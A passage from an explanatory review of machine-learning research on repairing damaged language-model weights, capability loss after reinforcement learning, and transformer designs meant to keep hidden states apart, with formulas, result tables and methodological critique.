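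The repaired copy solved 33.0 percent of the held-out problems. When Fan and colleagues applied only the change in layer 30, the copy solved 55.0 percent, nearly as many as the undamaged model. With only the changes to the other 19 matrices, it solved one problem out of 200. The model had located the fault, but its repair also kept the changes from its first guess, which lowered the score by 22 percentage points.

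The repair gave the eight rows new values that were unrelated to the lost weights but small enough not to overwhelm the rest of the computation. The copy's score on image tasks also rose from 7.3 to 70.2 percent, although the model had tested its edit only on text.

Smaller models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters left their damaged copies at 0 percent. In the 9B session, the model's code printed the spread of the damaged matrix, which was about eight times that of any other matrix, but the model's commentary didn't mention it. Each model size had only one repair session, so it is unclear how reliably the 27B model could repeat its success.

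### Why planted damage is easier to repair

If a model fails to repair a natural weakness, it may be bad at making repairs, or there may be no small edit that works. Fan and colleagues introduced the damage themselves to rule out the second possibility. This makes the test clear, but a success doesn't show that ordinary failures can be repaired with a small edit.

Bolla, Upadhayula and colleagues (2026), in *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space*, compared the two kinds of damage in models with up to 500 million parameters. They planted a fault by adding a vector pointing in one direction to 64 columns of the MLP output matrix in each of two layers. The repair estimates this direction, $u$, and removes it from the affected columns:

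$$w' = w-u\,(u^\top w)$$

Suppose a column is (1, 2) and the damage adds (3, 0), which gives (4, 2). Removing the horizontal direction leaves (0, 2), which eliminates the obstruction but also loses the original column's horizontal component of 1. The table shows percent accuracy on a test where models complete sentences with an adjective such as "cold" or "hot".

| Model | Original | Damaged | Repair by a fixed rule | Repair chosen by a language model |
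|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 75.0 | 2.1 | 74.5 | 74.5 |
| Pythia 70M | 70.3 | 0.0 | 66.1 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 76.6 | 0.0 | 54.2 | 76.6 |

Letting the language model test several repairs before choosing one made a difference only in Qwen, and even there another fixed rule also reached 76.6 percent. Most of the success came from using a repair method that matched the fault.

Bolla and colleagues then damaged four models by training them badly and applied a scripted series of weight edits. The undamaged models averaged 71.9 percent.

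| Cause of the damage | Damaged | After weight edits | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on unrelated text | 34.9 | 35.5 | 74.6 |
| Too high a learning rate | 60.2 | 60.8 | 76.8 |
| Training on swapped answers | 50.8 | 50.8 | 71.9 |

The weight edits improved the averages by at most 0.6 points. LoRA did far better, but it had the advantage of training on labeled examples of the test. It surpassed the undamaged models in two of the three conditions, so it must have taught the task as well as countering the damage.

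Several differences probably explain why planted damage is easier to repair than damage from training. Planted damage has to be extreme to break the model, so it stands out. When Fan and colleagues used noise 20 or 60 times the normal size, the 27B model stayed about as accurate as before. Planted damage also leaves all other weights unchanged, so removing it is enough. Training changes many weights together, usually by small amounts, and later layers adapt to the changed outputs of earlier ones. No single matrix has to look unusual, and resetting one may disrupt the others.

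Planted damage also becomes harder to repair when it is more widespread. With faults in four layers of SmolLM2, the fixed two-layer repair reached only 4.7 percent, while a scripted search that could edit four layers reached 71.9 percent. In Pythia, neither method restored any answers.

Fan and colleagues also let the 27B model edit its own undamaged weights. The model's main existing weakness was that many of its answers ran out of tokens. In one session it weakened a single direction in layer 8, which raised accuracy on new problems from 57.2 to 58.3 percent. The most successful edit raised accuracy by 6.6 points, but it wasn't local, because it changed one setting in every layer that uses linear attention (a form of attention that takes less compute and is used in part of this model). Some of the 6.6-point gain may come from answers that now fit within the token limit, so raising the limit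 could shrink the gain.

### Training that costs a model other answers

In experiments by Bolla and colleagues, training on unrelated text lowered BERT's accuracy from 65.6 to 0.5 percent and Qwen2.5 0.5B's from 76.6 to 9.4 percent, while SmolLM2 stayed at 75.0 percent. In Qwen, 25 steps of LoRA training raised accuracy to 83.9 percent. The test covered things that didn't appear in the LoRA training examples, so Qwen probably still contained information about their properties and had mainly stopped producing it in the required form.

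Training that improves a model's usual performance can also leave it unable to solve some problems it could solve before. Li and colleagues tested models on 300 math problems before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers. Training Qwen2.5 32B with a method called DAPO raised the share of problems it solved in normal use from 55.0 to 69.7 percent. But the share it solved at least once in 200 attempts fell from 96.0 to 82.7 percent, a loss of 40 problems, and allowing 400 attempts didn't recover them.

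The loss depends on how the model is trained. Another reinforcement learning method, SimpleRL, left the second figure almost unchanged in a 7B model. Among versions of an OLMo model, reinforcement learning on math lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts from 74.0 to 60.7 percent, while fine-tuning on worked solutions raised it to 82.0 percent. Reinforcement learning often concentrates probability on the answers a model already favors, so its attempts vary less. Sampling more randomly might therefore recover some of the lost answers.

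Neither study measured hidden states in these experiments, so it is unclear whether the representations collapsed. In *Represented but misread*, fine-tuning similarly repaired judgments of negated statements but made some of the same models worse at telling human text from AI text.

### What a fair repair test needs

Researchers should set aside some of the failures before they choose a layer or train anything, and report accuracy on those alone. These should include rephrased versions, since some of the repairs in Qwen3 8B depended on the wording. A public benchmark is a useful addition, but it mixes failures with questions the model already answered correctly.

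When the 27B model edited layer 8 of its own weights, 289 of 3,920 answers became right and 247 became wrong, a net gain of 1.1 percentage points. The edit repaired about 17 percent of the original failures, more than steering or layer tuning achieved on reworded problems in *Fragile Reasoning*. Many of these changes may be random, because two runs of the same model with the same settings also gave some different answers.

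None of these four studies compared its repair with retraining all the weights. A fair comparison would use the same examples and the same amount of computation for both methods, and give each its own learning rate. Otherwise, a local repair may do better only because the other method was set up badly, as may have happened with LoRA in Llama. Poor setup may also explain why the adapters that Labiosa and colleagues trained on misspelled problems mostly lowered accuracy.

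A targeted repair should beat a control that applies the same procedure to randomly chosen layers or rows, repeated several times. Liu and colleagues ran this control for four of their narrow repairs. Bolla and colleagues tried five random pairs of layers in each damaged model. The best pair reached 39.6 percent in SmolLM2, 1.6 percent in Qwen and 0 percent in Pythia, far below the targeted repairs. They ran this control only on planted damage.

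## Can a different architecture prevent collapse?

Repairs start from a model that is already trained, whereas a different design could keep hidden states apart from the start. Researchers have changed the transformer to give each layer the identity of the token it is processing, to limit how much attention mixes tokens, and to give deep layers more influence. Most of these designs predict text somewhat better than a standard transformer, and a few measurably keep states further apart. It is mostly unclear whether this separation explains the better predictions.

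### How close states limit an MLP

A standard transformer looks up a token's vector once, before the first layer. *TIDE*, a paper from Apple, traces two problems to this single lookup. Rare tokens get poorly trained starting vectors because they seldom appear in the training text. Tokens that occur in similar contexts, such as "their" and "there" or "ibuprofen" and "acetaminophen", get nearly equal hidden states, which the paper calls contextual collapse.

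Suppose the states $h_u$ and $h_v$ of two tokens are at most $\delta$ apart. Let $\Lambda$ be the largest factor by which the MLP can stretch the distance between two inputs. Its outputs for the two tokens are then at most $\Lambda\delta$ apart. If the task requires outputs $g_u$ and $g_v$ that are $C$ apart, the triangle inequality gives

$$C \le \|g_u-\mathrm{MLP}(h_u)\| + \Lambda\delta + \|\mathrm{MLP}(h_v)-g_v\|$$

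The two errors therefore add up to at least $C-\Lambda\delta$, and the larger one is at least half of that:

$$\text{larger error} \ge \frac{C-\Lambda\delta}{2}$$

With $\delta=0.1$, $\Lambda=5$ and $C=2$, the outputs are at most 0.5 apart, so at least one of them misses its target by at least 0.75. With $\Lambda=20$, this minimum error falls to zero, and the MLP may be able to separate the tokens perfectly.

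The Apple team argues that a large $\Lambda$ would also amplify noise in every other input. But $\Lambda$ describes only the direction that the MLP stretches most. An MLP could strongly stretch the direction that separates "their" from "there" and leave other directions unchanged.

The team's own measurements suggest that information is not always permanently lost when states become nearly equal. In a Llama-type model with 1 billion parameters, the nearly equal states of paired tokens moved apart in the last few layers, though less so for numbers. Each pair of sentences differed in only one token, so this separation must have come from the small difference that remained at that token.

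### A token memory at every layer

*TIDE* adds $K$ tables to the model, each with a row for every token in the vocabulary. If $a^{(l)}$ is the state of token $v$ after attention in layer $l$, and $n=\mathrm{Norm}(a^{(l)})$, the new layer computes

$$h^{(l)} = a^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}(n) + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k\,\mathrm{Norm}(E_k[v]), \qquad \alpha=\mathrm{softmax}(W_r\,n)$$

$E_k[v]$ is the token's row in table $k$. The matrix $W_r$ determines how much of each row to add, with one further option that adds nothing. Two different tokens with identical states can still receive different additions, because the rows depend only on the token's identity. The proof shows that useful rows exist, but not that training will find them.

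After this change, the team measured larger distances between states, mainly from the middle layers on, with the largest increases for numbers. But these are absolute distances, and adding vectors at every layer can also make the states longer, which may explain part of the increase. The team didn't test whether the model confused the paired tokens less often in its answers.

The table shows average scores on eight tests, in percent.

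| Model size | Tables added | Standard | With token memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 million | 8 | 59.7 | 60.7 |
| 1 billion | 2 | 61.4 | 62.6 |
| 1 billion | 8 | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| 1 billion | 24 | 61.4 | 63.7 |
| 3 billion | 8 | 67.2 | 68.3 |

Much of the gain at 1 billion parameters comes from BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions. Using 24 tables raised accuracy on BoolQ from 61.7 to 69.5 percent, while always answering "yes" would score about 62 percent. Without BoolQ, the average gain falls from 2.3 points to about 1.4.

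The results fit the rare-token explanation better than the collapse explanation. Eight tables lowered the loss by 0.70 nats on the rarest tenth of tokens but by only 0.07 on the most frequent tenth, so common words such as "their" gained least. In the last layer, the option to add nothing received 53 percent of the weight for the rarest tokens and 89 percent for the most frequent.

The team attributes the gain on rare tokens to $K$ tables receiving $K$ times as much gradient. But extra tables don't make a token appear more often in training. In the team's example, the rarest tokens appear about 1,660 times in 200 billion tokens of training text, and every table is trained on those same occurrences. The team also estimates that the most common tokens get about a million times as much training signal as the rarest. Measured by number of updates, the ratio is closer to 7,400 to one, because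 a token's vector changes at most once per training step and there are only about 12 million steps.

The gains may also come from the tables' size. The 24 tables hold 6.3 billion numbers, about six times as many as the model, although each token uses only a few rows. A fair test would give the standard model the same amount of storage in some other form.

Adding the memory at every layer may also be unnecessary. In the trained model, removing it from the first layer destroyed the predictions, but removing it from any single layer between the fifth and the thirteenth raised perplexity by less than about 2 percent.

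### Attention that can ignore a token

Softmax gives every token at least some attention, so many irrelevant tokens can together take most of it. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, replaced softmax with a function called α-entmax, which can set weights to exactly zero:

$$p_i = \max\big(0,\ (\alpha-1)z_i-\tau\big)^{\frac{1}{\alpha-1}}$$

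Here $z_i$ is the attention score of token $i$, and $\tau$ is a threshold that makes the weights add up to one. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the function approaches softmax. With $\alpha=2$ and scores of 2, 1.8 and 0.5, the threshold is 1.4 and the weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Adding another 999 tokens with a score of 0.5 would not change these weights. Under softmax, they would reduce the first token's weight from 0.49 to 0.004.

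This avoids the dilution that makes final states converge on long inputs. Vasylenko and colleagues proved that for some inputs, adding one token moves the final state by at least a fixed distance, however long the input is. In a constructed example, the gap persisted up to 128,000 tokens, while under softmax it shrank towards zero.

The guarantee doesn't cover every input. One exception is a 0 followed by a row of ones, when $\alpha=2$ and the 0's score is 0.5 higher than each 1's. As the row grows, the weight on the 0 approaches 0.5 instead of vanishing, so the model can still tell that the row contains a 0. But the averages for $n$ and $n+1$ ones still get closer together as $n$ grows, so the model can still miscount the ones.

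Zero weights also reduce over-squashing by leaving fewer paths between tokens. If each position attends to 10 tokens instead of 1,000, the number of paths through three layers falls from up to a billion to up to a thousand, and each remaining path can carry more. In an eight-layer network that had to copy distant tokens, gradients stayed much larger than under softmax. But a token with zero weight has no influence through that head, and its score receives no gradient that could correct a mistake.

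With a fixed $\alpha$, a head may ignore too much of a long text, because the range of scores tends to widen with length. The researchers' adaptive version, ASEntmax, therefore multiplies the scores by $\delta+\beta(\log n)^\gamma$, where $n$ is the length and each head learns how to set the other values. After training on sequences of 64 tokens, it looked up stored items with 95.3 percent accuracy in sequences of 65,000 tokens. In language modeling, it retrieved information better than softmax at eight times the training length and matched it on short texts. A different way of encoding position also contributed to the results on the artificial tasks, where it helped every method.

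### Changing how attention scores combine

Kobyzev, Ghaddar and colleagues (2025), in *Integral Transformer*, computed several sets of attention scores and averaged them before the softmax:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{Q_sK_s^\top}{\sqrt{d/S}}\right)$$

$Q_s$ and $K_s$ contain short queries and keys with $d/S$ entries each, where $d$ is the usual size of a head. The sum of the short vectors' dot products equals the dot product of the long vectors made by joining them, so the formula is ordinary attention with all scores divided by an additional $\sqrt S$, or about 2.8 for the eight sets in the main experiments. A standard model could learn the same function by shrinking its query weights. The main difference may be that attention is flatter at the start of training, though encoding position separately in each short vector could also matter.

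Using this attention in the upper half of the layers raised a 1.2-billion-parameter model's average score on eight tests from 47.2 to 48.9 percent. Kobyzev and colleagues also report less rank collapse, but they measured the rank of the attention weights, not the hidden states. In the second-to-last layer, this rank was higher than in the standard model for 93 percent of the samples. High rank doesn't prevent mixing, since the weights of 0.75 and 0.25 in the earlier two-token example form a full-rank matrix and still halve the difference between the tokens in every layer.

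A higher rank also didn't guarantee much better answers. In the third-to-last layer, two alternative designs with 125 million parameters had a higher rank than the standard model for every sample, but their average scores were only 0.5 and 0.7 points better.

Masumura and Taki (2025), in *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, measured the similarity of the tokens themselves. They borrowed an idea from Hopfield networks, which are models of memory, and passed attention scores from layer to layer:

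$$H_l=\alpha' H_{l-1}+(1-\alpha')\frac{Q_lK_l^\top}{\sqrt d}, \qquad X_{l+1}=\alpha X_l+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{softmax}(H_l)V_l$$

$H_l$ is a running average of the scores, $X_l$ contains the token vectors entering the attention step, and $V_l$ contains the values. In the language models, $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ were both 0.5. In a standard GPT-2 Medium, the most common cosine similarity between two tokens was about 1. The peak near 1 disappeared with the new attention. The cosines were computed without subtracting the mean vector, so a smaller shared offset could explain part of the change.

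Perplexity fell from 20.9 to 19.6 in GPT-2 Medium but only from 14.5 to 14.3 in a small Llama-type model. In image models, accuracy on ImageNet rose by up to a percentage point, but the smallest model got slightly worse at CIFAR-100, a test with 100 kinds of object. When Masumura and Taki reused the ImageNet model for other tasks, accuracy rose from 81 to 94 percent on flowers but fell from 95 to 84 percent on dog breeds.

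Their theorem shows that passing scores along raises the upper limit on token differences in pure attention networks, but this doesn't guarantee larger differences. In four-layer image models without skip connections, the new attention raised accuracy on the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset from 57 to 86 percent. With 12 layers, both versions performed at chance.

Gated attention changes the output of attention instead of its scores:

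$$\mathrm{output}=\sigma(XW_g)\odot\mathrm{Attn}(X)$$

The function $\sigma$ gives values between 0 and 1, which scale each channel of the output. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, such gates greatly changed the geometry by removing most attention sinks and massive activations, but they hardly improved perplexity.

### Scaling what the layers add or receive

To keep the tokens in a randomly initialized model from becoming more alike with depth, Noci and colleagues reduced what each component adds. In a model with $L$ layers, the equations become

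$$Z=X+\frac{1}{\sqrt L}\mathrm{Attn}(X), \qquad X'=Z+\frac{1}{\sqrt L}\mathrm{MLP}(Z)$$

Without the scaling, each layer doubles the squared length of the part that all tokens share, relative to the rest, so it grows by a factor of about 4 billion over 32 layers. With the scaling, each layer increases it by only 1/32 of its current value, for a total factor of 2.7.

The benefit for translation was modest. Noci and colleagues trained a model with six encoder and six decoder layers using plain gradient descent. Replacing normalization with the new scaling raised its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 31.4 to 32.8. Also adjusting the scale of the attention scores raised it to 35.7, about the same as the 35.4 of a standard model trained with the usual Adam optimizer.

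A different problem is that deep layers may hardly change the hidden state at all. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple explanation. If each layer adds an independent vector of length 1, the residual stream has a length of about $\sqrt l$ after $l$ layers. After 100 layers, the next addition is only a tenth as long as the stream. Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, proposed LayerNorm Scaling, which shrinks the normalized input to each component of layer $l$:

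$$\mathrm{Norm}_l(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt l}\,\mathrm{Norm}(x)$$

This scaling cut the variance of the last layer's output from 175 to about 25 in a 130-million-parameter model. It also lowered perplexity from 17.0 to 15.7 in a 1-billion-parameter model and loss from 2.69 to 2.50 in a 7-billion-parameter model, though the 7-billion-parameter model trained on only 20 billion tokens, about three per parameter. Sun and colleagues also found that deleting deep layers from the 130-million-parameter model did more harm with scaling than without it, which suggests that these layers contributed more with scaling.

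It isn't obvious why smaller inputs should make deep layers more influential. In the simple picture above, the addition at layer 32 is about 0.18 times as long as the stream. If the addition at each layer $l$ is multiplied by $1/\sqrt l$, the stream grows more slowly, but the ratio falls to about 0.09. Trained models may behave differently, because their layers learn to produce larger outputs.

*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) reports that LayerNorm Scaling did not discernibly improve the use of deep layers and seemed to concentrate computation in earlier ones. Adding layers gradually during training did make models use their depth more. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse as their depth increased beyond 96 layers, while standard models kept improving up to 256.

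Similar layers may still be useful. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) presents evidence that they reduce errors by averaging, much as the average of several rough estimates is usually more accurate than a single one.

Some developers have adopted such scaling. *IMU-1* (2026) describes a small language model with LayerNorm Scaling. To keep training stable, the large model in *Pangu Ultra* (2025) also normalizes each component's output and uses an initial scale that is smaller for models with more layers.

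### Attention over earlier layers

The residual stream adds up the outputs of all earlier layers with equal weight. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, let each layer choose its own weights. In *Depth Memory* (2026), the equation for the input to layer $l$ is

$$a_l=\sum_{i=0}^{l-1}\alpha_{l,i}\,v_i, \qquad \alpha_{l,i}=\frac{\exp\big(q_l\cdot\mathrm{Norm}(v_i)\big)}{\sum_{j=0}^{l-1}\exp\big(q_l\cdot\mathrm{Norm}(v_j)\big)}$$

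The vector $v_0$ is the token's starting vector, the other $v_i$ are the outputs of earlier layers, and $q_l$ is a learned vector. Because the weights add up to one, the input can't be longer than the longest vector in the sum. A deep layer can also put most of its weight on $v_0$ and recover the token's identity without any extra tables. But for a rare token, it would recover the same poorly trained vector.

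Researchers from the team behind the Kimi models tested the design in a model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token. After training on 1.4 trillion tokens, outputs and gradients were more even in size across layers, and scores were higher on every test. According to what appears to be a copy of the project's documentation on codekk, accuracy rose from 73.5 to 74.6 percent on MMLU and from 36.9 to 44.4 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The GPQA-Diamond gain is about 15 questions. The test was at a much larger scale than those of the other designs. The results show that layers contribute more evenly, but they don't show that different tokens or texts stay further apart.

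Attention over layers can itself become diffuse. In *Delta Attention Residuals*, Luo and Cai (2026) found that the largest weight in deep layers was only about 0.2. Their method attends instead to the change each component makes to the hidden state, which raised the largest weight to about 0.6. Perplexity fell by 1.7 to 8.2 percent in models with 220 million to 7.6 billion parameters. The problem may not affect every version, because Luo and Cai describe the original design as attending to accumulated hidden states, while the equation above uses separate layer outputs.

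*Dual Attention Residuals* (2026) compares the losses of three versions of a 7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. The standard version had a loss of 2.814, and the version with Attention Residuals had a loss of 2.785. The paper's new design, which retrieves earlier outputs through two streams, had a loss of 2.739.

Sebastian Raschka's *Attention Residuals* explains that hyper-connections keep several residual streams at the same depth and learn how to mix them, whereas Attention Residuals select from earlier depths. *LayerRoPE* also widens the residual stream, and it had the lowest loss of the designs tested at every depth up to 512 layers.

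*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter model that uses a version of Attention Residuals that groups layers into blocks. In the developers' tests on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, this version lowered the loss by about 0.017 and raised accuracy on English GSM8K problems by 4.9 points. The released Kimi Linear model still uses ordinary residuals, according to Sebastian Raschka. But *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) mentions Kimi K3 as a candidate for converting Attention Residuals to a more efficient form, which suggests that K3 uses them.

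### Costs and existing models

The designs differ greatly in what they cost:

| Design | Main extra cost |
|---|---|
| Token memory (24 tables, 1 billion parameters) | 3.2 GB of storage at 4 bits per number; 21% more time per token |
| ASEntmax | Specialized code for fast attention |
| Hopfield attention | Passing a score for every pair of tokens from layer to layer |
| LayerNorm Scaling | Almost none |
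| Attention Residuals in blocks | Storing one vector per token for each block, with about eight blocks in the largest tests |

The main drawback of changing a finished model's architecture is that the model would need retraining. Its weights are fitted to the hidden states that the old design produces, so an abrupt change to the design would give later layers input unlike what they were trained on. Nearly all the models described here were therefore trained with the new design from the start.

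It may be possible to convert an existing model gradually, because several designs include the standard transformer as a special or limiting case. The token memory has no effect if the model always adds nothing, and α-entmax approaches softmax as $\alpha$ approaches 1. A trained model could start from such a setting and learn to use the new parts through further training. Luo and Cai report that ordinary fine-tuning can convert pretrained models to their design. If a converted model improved, it would need to be compared with the original given the same amount of further training, since that training alone might teach the model distinctions it had missed.
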